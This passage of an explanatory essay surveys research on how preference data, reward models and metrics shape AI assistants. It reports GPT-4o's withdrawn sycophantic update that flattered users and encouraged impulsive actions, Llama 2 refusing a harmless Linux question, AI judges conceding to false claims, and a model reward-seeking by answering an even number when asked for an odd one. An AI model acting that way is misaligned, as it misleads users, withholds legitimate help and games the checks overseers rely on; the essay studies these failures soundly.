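They also tested whether the scores predict people's preferences. For 140 of the prompts, 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would get 50. The full rubric agreed with the crowd's average ranking on 75 per cent of pairs, and the short one on 76. So the rubrics predict the group's average preferences fairly well but any given person's rather poorly. A developer who trained on them would give people what the group wanted on average, which on contested subjects may be quite different from what a particular user wants.

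### What the companies don't publish

The documents leave out most of what happens between a stated intention and a trained model. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. Developers usually buy human data from outside firms under contracts with long, detailed instructions, and they expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Discarding data requires judging which answers were bad, and the public policies don't record those judgments.

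The policies also don't show what a model has learned. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI says its public Spec may omit details and its released models don't yet fully follow it. Training can lag behind a new version of a policy, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or produce the right answers for unintended reasons. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios to measure how closely its models comply with the Spec.

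Even if a model followed the document well, that wouldn't prove that the document caused the behaviour. OpenAI used to tell its models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, and says that newer models learn to do this in reinforcement learning. A model could similarly have learned a rule about politics or offence from its annotators or pretraining text before anyone wrote the rule down.

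## Experiments that change one design choice at a time

Several research groups have tested the effects of decisions that company documents barely mention, changing one decision at a time. These include how to combine people's ratings, which annotators to drop and which base model to start from. Most of the groups used small open models, which take little compute to train repeatedly.

### Combining people's ratings

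*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range of these experiments. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed 85 per cent of the time.

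The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They repeated the training with five ways of handling disagreement and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the resulting answers. The table shows how far the average score fell from its level before this training. The score appears to run from 0 to 1, since Ali and colleagues describe a difference of 0.049 as about five percentage points.

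| What the researchers did with disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | 0.158 |
| Kept only the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority vote did. The difference was 0.084, or about eight points on a hundred-point scale.

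Some of the difference may come from the amount of training data. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 toxicity ratings to learn from, while a majority vote leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 answers. Requiring full agreement leaves roughly 260 answers, so it is not surprising that this version did so badly. Comparing averaging with majority vote is more informative, because averaging also leaves one label per answer and still did better by 0.071. Suppose two people strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and a third strongly agrees. A majority vote ignores the third rating and records a 1, while the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2 because the third rating still affects the label.

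*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a test on a live chat product in which the handling of conflicting labels had almost no effect. The test used preference models trained on comparisons from user traffic, each labelled by three annotators. One version kept all the labels, including conflicting ones, and another kept one label per comparison, chosen at random. On comparisons where the annotators agreed, the first version was right 70.6 per cent of the time and the second 71.0 per cent. On another set, the figures were 72.1 and 72.5 per cent. The nearest equivalent in the toxicity experiment was the gap between 0.242 and 0.146.

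These results are compatible because one measures how well a model predicts annotators' choices and the other measures what a trained assistant writes. Prediction accuracy can also fail to reveal damage that shows up later. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10 per cent of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were reversed. The gap had halved by 16 per cent reversed labels in a model with 86 million parameters, and by 33 per cent in a model with 2 billion.

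Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, the picks were no better than random. The faulty model's own scores nevertheless kept rising as it had more candidates to pick from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the system was improving. (A reward model trained on the original labels judged which picks were better, so the test assumes that those labels were good.)

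### Comparing the size of different choices

Ali and colleagues used the same toxicity score in several experiments, so the effects of those choices can go in one ranking.

| Choice | Options compared | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Direct preference optimization or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
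| Who gave the ratings | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating or averages | 0.013 |

In each row, the first option gave the less toxic model. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, has a model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The comparison of algorithms used toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. The two-point scale dropped neutral ratings, so it changed the amount of data as well as the level of detail. The reduction was 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

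Relative figures make some of these choices look more important than they are. Moving from a two-point to a five-point rating scale improved the reduction in toxicity by 22 per cent, while Ali and colleagues report the contrasts between demographic groups as 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. On the common scale, however, changing the rating scale and changing the raters' gender moved toxicity by nearly the same amount (0.044 and 0.035).

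The other group comparisons concern emotional awareness, meaning how well an answer recognises and considers the user's feelings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. The groups contributed equal numbers of ratings. None of the effects carried over between toxicity and emotional awareness. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, made no significant difference to emotional awareness. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, with agreement scores between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

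### Who decides which model is better

Conservative participants rated the same answers as 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher than White participants did. Yet the models trained on their ratings scored as less emotionally aware. Perhaps generous ratings make it harder for a model to learn to tell good answers from bad. Or GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, may judge emotional awareness more as the liberal and White participants did. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against human experts and found 85 per cent agreement, but choosing the experts is another decision about whose standard to use.

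Toxicity has the same problem. The participants' instructions defined it as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups, and an assistant that politely refused every request would do very well by that definition. Participants did not treat toxicity as the opposite of a good answer, since they rated about a fifth of the answers they considered emotionally aware as toxic. So keeping disagreement worked "better" in the sense that it produced less of what GPT-4o-mini classified as toxic. A developer who wanted a model to follow the majority's standards would need a different test, and majority vote might do better on it.

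The choice of which quality people rated made no detectable difference to the emotional awareness score. Training on emotional awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083, training on toxicity ratings by 0.068, and training on both by 0.084.

All the prompts in this study concerned gender, and one uncensored model with 7 billion parameters wrote all the answers. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. This setup gave participants many offensive answers to rate, so the trained models had a lot to learn to avoid. The same design choices would probably matter less for a commercial assistant that is already polite. The comparison between political groups is also less certain because only 208 of the 1,095 participants described themselves as conservative or rather conservative.

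### Dropping inconsistent annotators

Developers often discard the work of annotators they consider unreliable. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations don't reflect real preferences. For example, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls the maximum harmfulness score of 100, and gave a reworded version of it a 0.

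The reactor example comes from PluriHarms, a public dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Most ratings were less erratic than in that example. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. These figures come from only three pairs of equivalent requests.

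To measure consistency more broadly, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, keeping only the labels on which all three models agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five of her ratings, they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

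Suppose someone's ratings of five privacy requests have a variance of 200, while random sets of five of her ratings have an average variance of 800. The ratio of the two is 0.25, which suggests that she has a settled view of privacy. A ratio near 1 would mean that her privacy ratings vary about as much as a random selection of her ratings.

An obvious weakness of the measure is that someone who gives every privacy request about 80 without thinking will look more consistent than someone who carefully gives a trivial request 10 and a serious one 90. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that people can consistently apply an odd interpretation of the question.

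The paper splits the annotators at the median consistency. The more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or six to seven points, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13.19 points as the effect of filtering.

The paper also simulates a developer who asks five annotators about each request and counts it as harmful if most of them rate it above 50. Compared with using everyone, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when the five came from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. The paper's headline figure is that filtering changes the verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. This appears to be the sum of the two results, since 28 is 18.7 per cent of the 150 requests in PluriHarms. If so,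 removing only the inconsistent annotators would change the verdict on about 11 per cent, which is still a lot for a step that a developer might describe as cleaning the data.

Even if the consistent annotators' ratings are more valid, the developer still has to decide how much inconsistency to accept. The ratios vary continuously, with no gap between good annotators and bad ones to set the cutoff, and an annotator's politics, age, education and other traits predict almost nothing about them. A cutoff at the median discards half the annotators, while a looser one keeps more of them and more noise. Because the consistent annotators were also stricter, the choice affects how cautious a model trained on the remaining ratings is likely to be. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the right threshold depends on how the harm of discarding good data compares with the harm of keeping bad data. They did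 not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

Choosing between two answers doesn't guarantee a firm opinion either. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and explain why, but four times per person the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91 per cent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant praised the "specific and accurate information" in an answer they had just rejected, which contained factual errors. The experiment suggests that many of the choices were weakly held, or that people weren't paying much attention. It doesn't show that the recorded choices were wrong, because an ordinary pipeline would still have the original click on record.

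### Training annotators to fit the formula

Developers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the formula to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for every move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People watched pairs of short clips and chose between them.

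A person comparing two clips of a vehicle can sensibly choose between them in at least two ways. In one clip, the vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The first clip has the better score, but the second shows better driving, because the detour in the first adds six moves to collect two coins. The usual formula, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, assumes that people compare the scores within the clips. Another formula assumes that they compare regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. If people use one method and the algorithm assumes the other, the algorithm can learn the wrong reward.

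Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the rules, so they knew the true reward and could check what the algorithm learned. They then tried three ways of influencing people's choices:

- Displaying each clip's score or regret on the screen moved choices towards the matching formula and led to better learned rewards. Each group had 39 to 43 people. Real developers can't do this, because they would need to know the reward already.
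- Teaching people to calculate the score or the regret also worked on their choices, with ten people per group. But the rewards learned from people taught to use the score were worse than those from untrained people. When participants moved to a different game, those taught to use the score kept doing so, while those taught to use regret showed no significant change. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired them out.
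- Changing the question had smaller effects, with nine people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly moved choices towards the score. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly move them towards regret.

In a version of the game that involved chance, neither of two reworded questions had a significant effect in the intended direction, but one significantly shifted people towards a formula the researchers had not been aiming for. Anyone who writes instructions for annotators might take this as a warning, though the experiment had ten people per group and needs repeating.

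Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That claim is fair for a game whose scoring the researchers taught. It would be much harder to defend if a company trained annotators to judge whether an assistant should give moral advice. Without a true reward to compare the results with, the company couldn't tell whether it had helped annotators express their opinions or had given them new ones. The two formulas also make little difference for single chat answers. They matter more when a system carries out a long task, because a good decision can then lead to a bad immediate result.

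### Choosing which answers people see

The Borda count example showed that the selection of candidate answers can determine which one wins. A more common problem may be that all the candidates are alike.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had selected three of the replies to reflect different values. For example, one reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" might be about the support of faith, and another about giving it time.

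The survey used two dimensions from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both, though their average scores clustered around the middle. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people scored within the range the models covered.

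That percentage depends on several of the researchers' choices, including the two dimensions they picked. The main analysis also leaves out every case where someone preferred the fourth reply, an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. GPT-4o matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Still, the researchers chose these dimensions because they are among the broadest known differences in human values, so a dataset that misses them will probably miss subtler ones.

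Developers usually get several candidate answers by running the same model repeatedly with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four answers produced this way included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time. Adding randomness did not reliably raise these figures. They then asked a model to write all four answers at once and told it to "represent diverse values". The figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent, although the instruction did not mention traditional or survival values.

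This also changed what models could learn. The researchers tried four ways of steering a model towards each of the four kinds of values. All four methods worked poorly with ordinary candidates, even those from 21 different models, and all worked better with diverse candidates from one model. Hiring a more representative group of annotators would not have solved the problem, because annotators can only choose from the answers they are shown. But the fix also involves a judgment, since a model now selects which values are different enough to include.

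### Changing the base model

A developer could settle all these questions about people and still get a different reward model by starting from a different base model. Brian Christian and his colleagues at Oxford showed this with a method that works only for very short answers. They give a reward model a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have it score every possible one-token reply. A token is a word or fragment of text that a model handles as a unit. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma about 256,000, few enough for a computer to score and rank them all.

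Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, applied this to ten leading open reward models. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked versions of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first.

The ten models also differed in how they ranked thousands of Wikipedia topics. The researchers compared these rankings with 1.8 million choices between such topics that volunteers had made on a website. Two reward models put a little over three-quarters of pairs in the same order on average, while a reward model and the volunteers agreed on just under two-thirds. The volunteers ranked the universe first. Five of the models ranked unconditional love first, one ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first, and one ranked sports bras first. The volunteers were not a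 representative sample, so the gap between them and the models is hard to interpret, but this doesn't affect the disagreement among the models.

The base model explained little of this variation in a regression that also included each reward model's ranking on a standard benchmark. The coefficient was 0.69 for benchmark ranking and 0.05 for base model. The contrast between love and freedom therefore needed a more careful test.

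Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They first retested the ten released models, using 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

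The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher group would beat a random one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time, so the groups overlap a lot. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they too favoured communion there. These figures describe released models, which differed in more than their base.

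For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical comparisons and training settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the beginning, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Changing the source of the comparisons made little difference, but increasing their number to around 100,000 made the gap small.

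Other base models may need more comparisons. When the researchers added reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap with either Llama or Gemma. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

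Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the base models themselves, before any reward training. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words. This held for both the versions tuned to follow instructions and the purely pretrained versions, which points to pretraining as the source. The comparison doesn't show what in pretraining was responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, size and much else. One-word answers also don't show how an assistant would advise someone deciding whether to move away from her family for a job.

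### Larger models and more data

Researchers can't simply extrapolate these effects to a frontier system, and the evidence on model size is mixed. In Wu's experiment, the larger model tolerated about twice as many reversed labels as the smaller one, so bad annotations may do less harm as models grow. But when Christian and colleagues compared base models with up to 70 billion parameters, the contrast between "freedom" and "love" generally increased with size. A large company may have enough comparisons to overcome such a leaning, if someone looks for it. Companies that pretrain their own models also face a different version of the choice, because they decide what text goes into the base model.

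Real pipelines combine many of these decisions, and the effect of one may depend on the others. A company that shows annotators more varied answers will probably see more disagreement, which makes its rule for handling disagreement more important. Ali and colleagues changed their rating scale and their treatment of disagreement in separate experiments, so their results can't show whether one alters the effect of the other.

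Replacing annotators with AI judges brings further choices. Wu tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are now old. After a model had chosen an answer, Wu calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine of the models almost always objected. But when Wu removed the explanation DeepSeek-R1 had given for its choice, it accepted the false claim 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. When explicitly pressed to change its answer, the typical model did so 91 per cent of the time. A developer using such a judge would therefore have to decide how much of its earlier reasoning to show it and how to phrase any follow-up question.

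## How metrics decide which model is released

Developers usually train many candidate models, with different data, settings and stopping points, and choose which one to release largely by score. Whoever picks the test therefore has a lot of influence over which model is released. Two reasonable tests can rank the candidates differently. Exact match and overlap did so very slightly for rewards in Google Maps, and the differences can be much larger for chat assistants.

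### A chain of stand-ins

Nobody can directly measure whether an assistant has good values, so developers use proxies. They use annotators' preferences as a proxy for values, a reward model's accuracy at predicting those preferences as a proxy for the preferences themselves, and benchmark scores as a proxy for the quality of the finished assistant. Results on any of these proxies can improve while the thing it is meant to measure gets worse.

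In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this "objective mismatch". The term comes from research on programs that learn to predict their surroundings and use the predictions to plan. Such a program's predictions can become more accurate on average without making it better at its task, if the improvement is in predicting things that don't affect the task.

In RLHF, a reward model can predict annotators' choices well and still train an assistant that does badly on benchmarks. But Lambert and Calandra write that engineers commonly assume a model is improving as long as its reward is rising. Their example is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", a question about closing a computer program. They suggest that reward models score certain phrases, such as safety warnings, too highly, and that training then teaches the assistant to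 overuse them.

Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often mismatch occurs. It calls for measuring how closely reward scores track later performance, which Lambert helped do two years later.

### Choosing a reward model by its score

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to compare reward models. They used questions with right and wrong answers as the standard instead of people's preferences, because preferences are subjective. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is correct, so guessing would get 25 per cent. The six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

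Correct answers are less clear-cut for safety prompts than for geometry problems. When one prompt asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, the benchmark counts a refusal as correct. Malik and colleagues knew that people disagree about such cases, so they left out whole categories of request, including subjective matters and requests that treat the assistant as human, and checked every remaining safety example by hand. Still, each safety item has one answer that at least partly declines and three that comply, and the benchmark always counts the one that declines as correct. A reward model that favoured every refusal would therefore score very well on these items, even if an assistant trained with it refused harmless requests, such as help with a Linux process.

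The overall score is a plain average of the six parts, so the 102 questions about ties count as much as the 495 about staying on topic. On this average, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, beats a small reward model from the developer Skywork by 79.5 to 78.4. If every question counted equally, Skywork's model would win by 84.4 to 80.4. A developer could reasonably defend either weighting.

The researchers then tested whether a good score predicts good results. In one test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks. Their RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their picks. In another test, the researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same assistant by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the assistant averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. The table shows five of the 17 reward models.

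| Model the reward model was built from | RewardBench 2 score | Result when picking answers | Result when training the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers, but training with it barely improved the assistant. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the models' different origins, since the assistant was a Tulu model and the reward model came from a different branch of the Llama family. Even among the well-matched reward models, those that scored between about 50 and 69 trained the assistant roughly equally well. A developer could have used the benchmark to identify a terrible reward model,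 but would have learned almost nothing from it about which of the decent ones would train the best assistant.

Reward models also tend to inherit a preference for text from the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Those built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Qwen. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A benchmark with answers from only one model family would give an advantage to reward models from that family, so the researchers used answers from 20 models.

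Benchmarks also change what developers build. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The two sets of scores matched less closely for other developers' models than for the researchers' own, which the researchers consider a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the old test. The researchers' models were also more alike, which could partly explain why their scores matched more closely.

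### Deciding what a reward model should ignore

Besides giving a reward model a single score, an audit can examine which properties of an answer the model rewards. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this for a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained partly on Anthropic's public comparisons. They first had to say what the model was supposed to reward. They listed 19 features and called two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, "targets". They called the other 17 "spoilers", meaning features a reward model might learn to reward by accident. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in all 160,800 comparisons with these features.

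The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each feature adds to an answer's score when the other features stay the same. After training on Anthropic's data, the reward model gave harmless answers 2.09 points more than harmful ones, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version, trained only on other datasets, had given harmless answers 0.85 points less than harmful ones. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By the researchers' labels, training had therefore moved the rewards in the right direction.

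Another developer could label the same features differently. Positive sentiment is a spoiler here, but a company selling a cheerful companion might want it as a target. Rewording a preferred answer to sound less positive, while keeping its meaning, raised the odds by 13 per cent that the reward model would stop agreeing with the annotators. That is a fault if tone shouldn't matter, but if the annotators liked the tone, the reward model had correctly learned one of their preferences.

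The reward model disagreed with the annotators on 26 per cent of comparisons, including 8 per cent on which the earlier version had agreed with them. The reason is hard to establish. Excluding pairs where it had no preference, GPT-4 Turbo matched the annotators' choice on only 34 per cent of the comparisons where both versions had disagreed with them, compared with 86 per cent where both had agreed. Many of the disputed human choices may have been careless, or the two language models may have rated helpfulness by similar standards that differ from people's. Revel and colleagues found some support for the first explanation, since many pairs were almost indistinguishable, but they warn that using language models to assess language models can become circular.

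One group of researchers needed a rule for pairs in which one answer was more helpful and the other less harmful. A footnote says they gave priority to helpfulness, but the example in that footnote gives priority to harmlessness. Auditing a reward model for a list of features can reveal a great deal about it, but only about the features somebody thought to list. In 2025, OpenAI released an update with a fault that its tests did not specifically measure.

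### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

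OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" but didn't mention any warnings before the launch. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, criticised the first account as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

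OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The company chooses the signals and their weights. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

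Before the launch, the update generally did well in the company's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users without the update, also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

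OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update, despite the positive results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

By OpenAI's own account, the metrics outweighed its testers' judgment, but people decided how much weight to give the metrics. The A/B test may have accurately measured what users liked, since they could easily enjoy flattery for a few days. The mistake was to infer that an update people liked was good for them. OpenAI accepts this, writing that interpreting the feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests specifically measured it.

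This episode is not enough to show that experts should overrule data. The testers' warning was vague and looks better in hindsight. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year, but it doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out fine, or give figures from the A/B test. User feedback, the kind of data that had misled the company, also helped it find and correct the problem after the launch. All of this comes from one company's account of one failure, written within a week.

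OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It would act on testers' impressions of these problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early test with volunteers and said it would announce even small updates. These changes give testers' judgment more weight, but OpenAI still chooses the testers and decides when their doubts are serious enough to block a launch.

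### Two companies measure political bias

When no accepted test exists, a company may have to define the quality it wants to measure. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by saying that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and that people need to trust it to be objective. Anthropic had reported on political bias in each new model since February 2025. Its method, Paired Prompts, compares a model's answers to requests on the same topic from opposing political sides.

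| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| What the grader looks for | Dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Whether both sides get equally good help, whether answers mention opposing views, refusals |
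| Main grader | GPT-5 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Headline result | GPT-5 models show about 30 per cent less bias than earlier ones | Claude Opus 4.1 is even-handed in 95 per cent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 |

Each company chose the prompts, the faults to look for and the grader, which was one of its own models. Neither rigged its test in any obvious way. On Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent and Grok 4 scored 96, both slightly higher than Anthropic's own models. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent.

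The two tests could easily give different results. Suppose an assistant mocks people who want higher taxes and people who want lower taxes in the same way. A comparison of the two answers might rate it as even-handed, while OpenAI's grader would mark down both answers for dismissing the user's view. Or suppose someone asks for an argument for gun control, and the assistant writes a persuasive one without mentioning the other side. Anthropic's main measure would not penalize this if the assistant argues equally well against gun control when asked, but Anthropic's separate measure of opposing views would register the omission.

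OpenAI's graders also needed a standard of neutrality, so the company paired each prompt with a reference answer that followed its Model Spec, according to *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5*. The test therefore measures how closely an assistant follows OpenAI's idea of neutrality. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that the company's paper reveals something other than what its talk of objectivity suggests. This seems right, since four of the five faults the test measures concern how the assistant treats users or presents itself and its refusals. An assistant could avoid all four and still get the facts about immigration wrong. Measuring the fifth, one-sided coverage, still requires somebody to judge how much attention each side deserves.

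OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Publishing the faults also lets critics object to a particular one. PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5* reports OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. This headline figure is harder to use because most people are asking about recipes, code or homework. The company found moderate bias on emotionally charged political prompts, where bias matters most.

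### Entering many models and reporting one

LMArena, an organisation separate from the developers, runs Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A high rank brings publicity, so companies have a reason to choose which model to release based on it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

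Choosing the best score from many model versions inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose ten versions all have a true rating of 1,300, and chance typically moves a measured rating by about ten points either way. On average, the highest of the ten measured ratings will be about 15 points too high, while a company that tests only one version would have no such advantage.

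Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed closed models to voters more often than open ones. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together had received less than a third. More data helps a company train models that do well with the site's voters.

LMArena replied that the paper contained errors, that its policy on private testing was public, and that any developer could submit several versions. It also argued that visitors keep voting after a model's release, which corrects lucky early scores. This does address the problem of chance, since new votes would bring the winner in the example above back towards 1,300. But they don't correct for a company choosing the version that voters find most charming. In April 2025, Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and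 the version people could download ranked far lower.

Visitors to the site vote according to their own preferences. The companies influence the results by deciding how many versions to enter and which one to put forward.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

So far, people have chosen models by a score. During reinforcement learning, a model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4.

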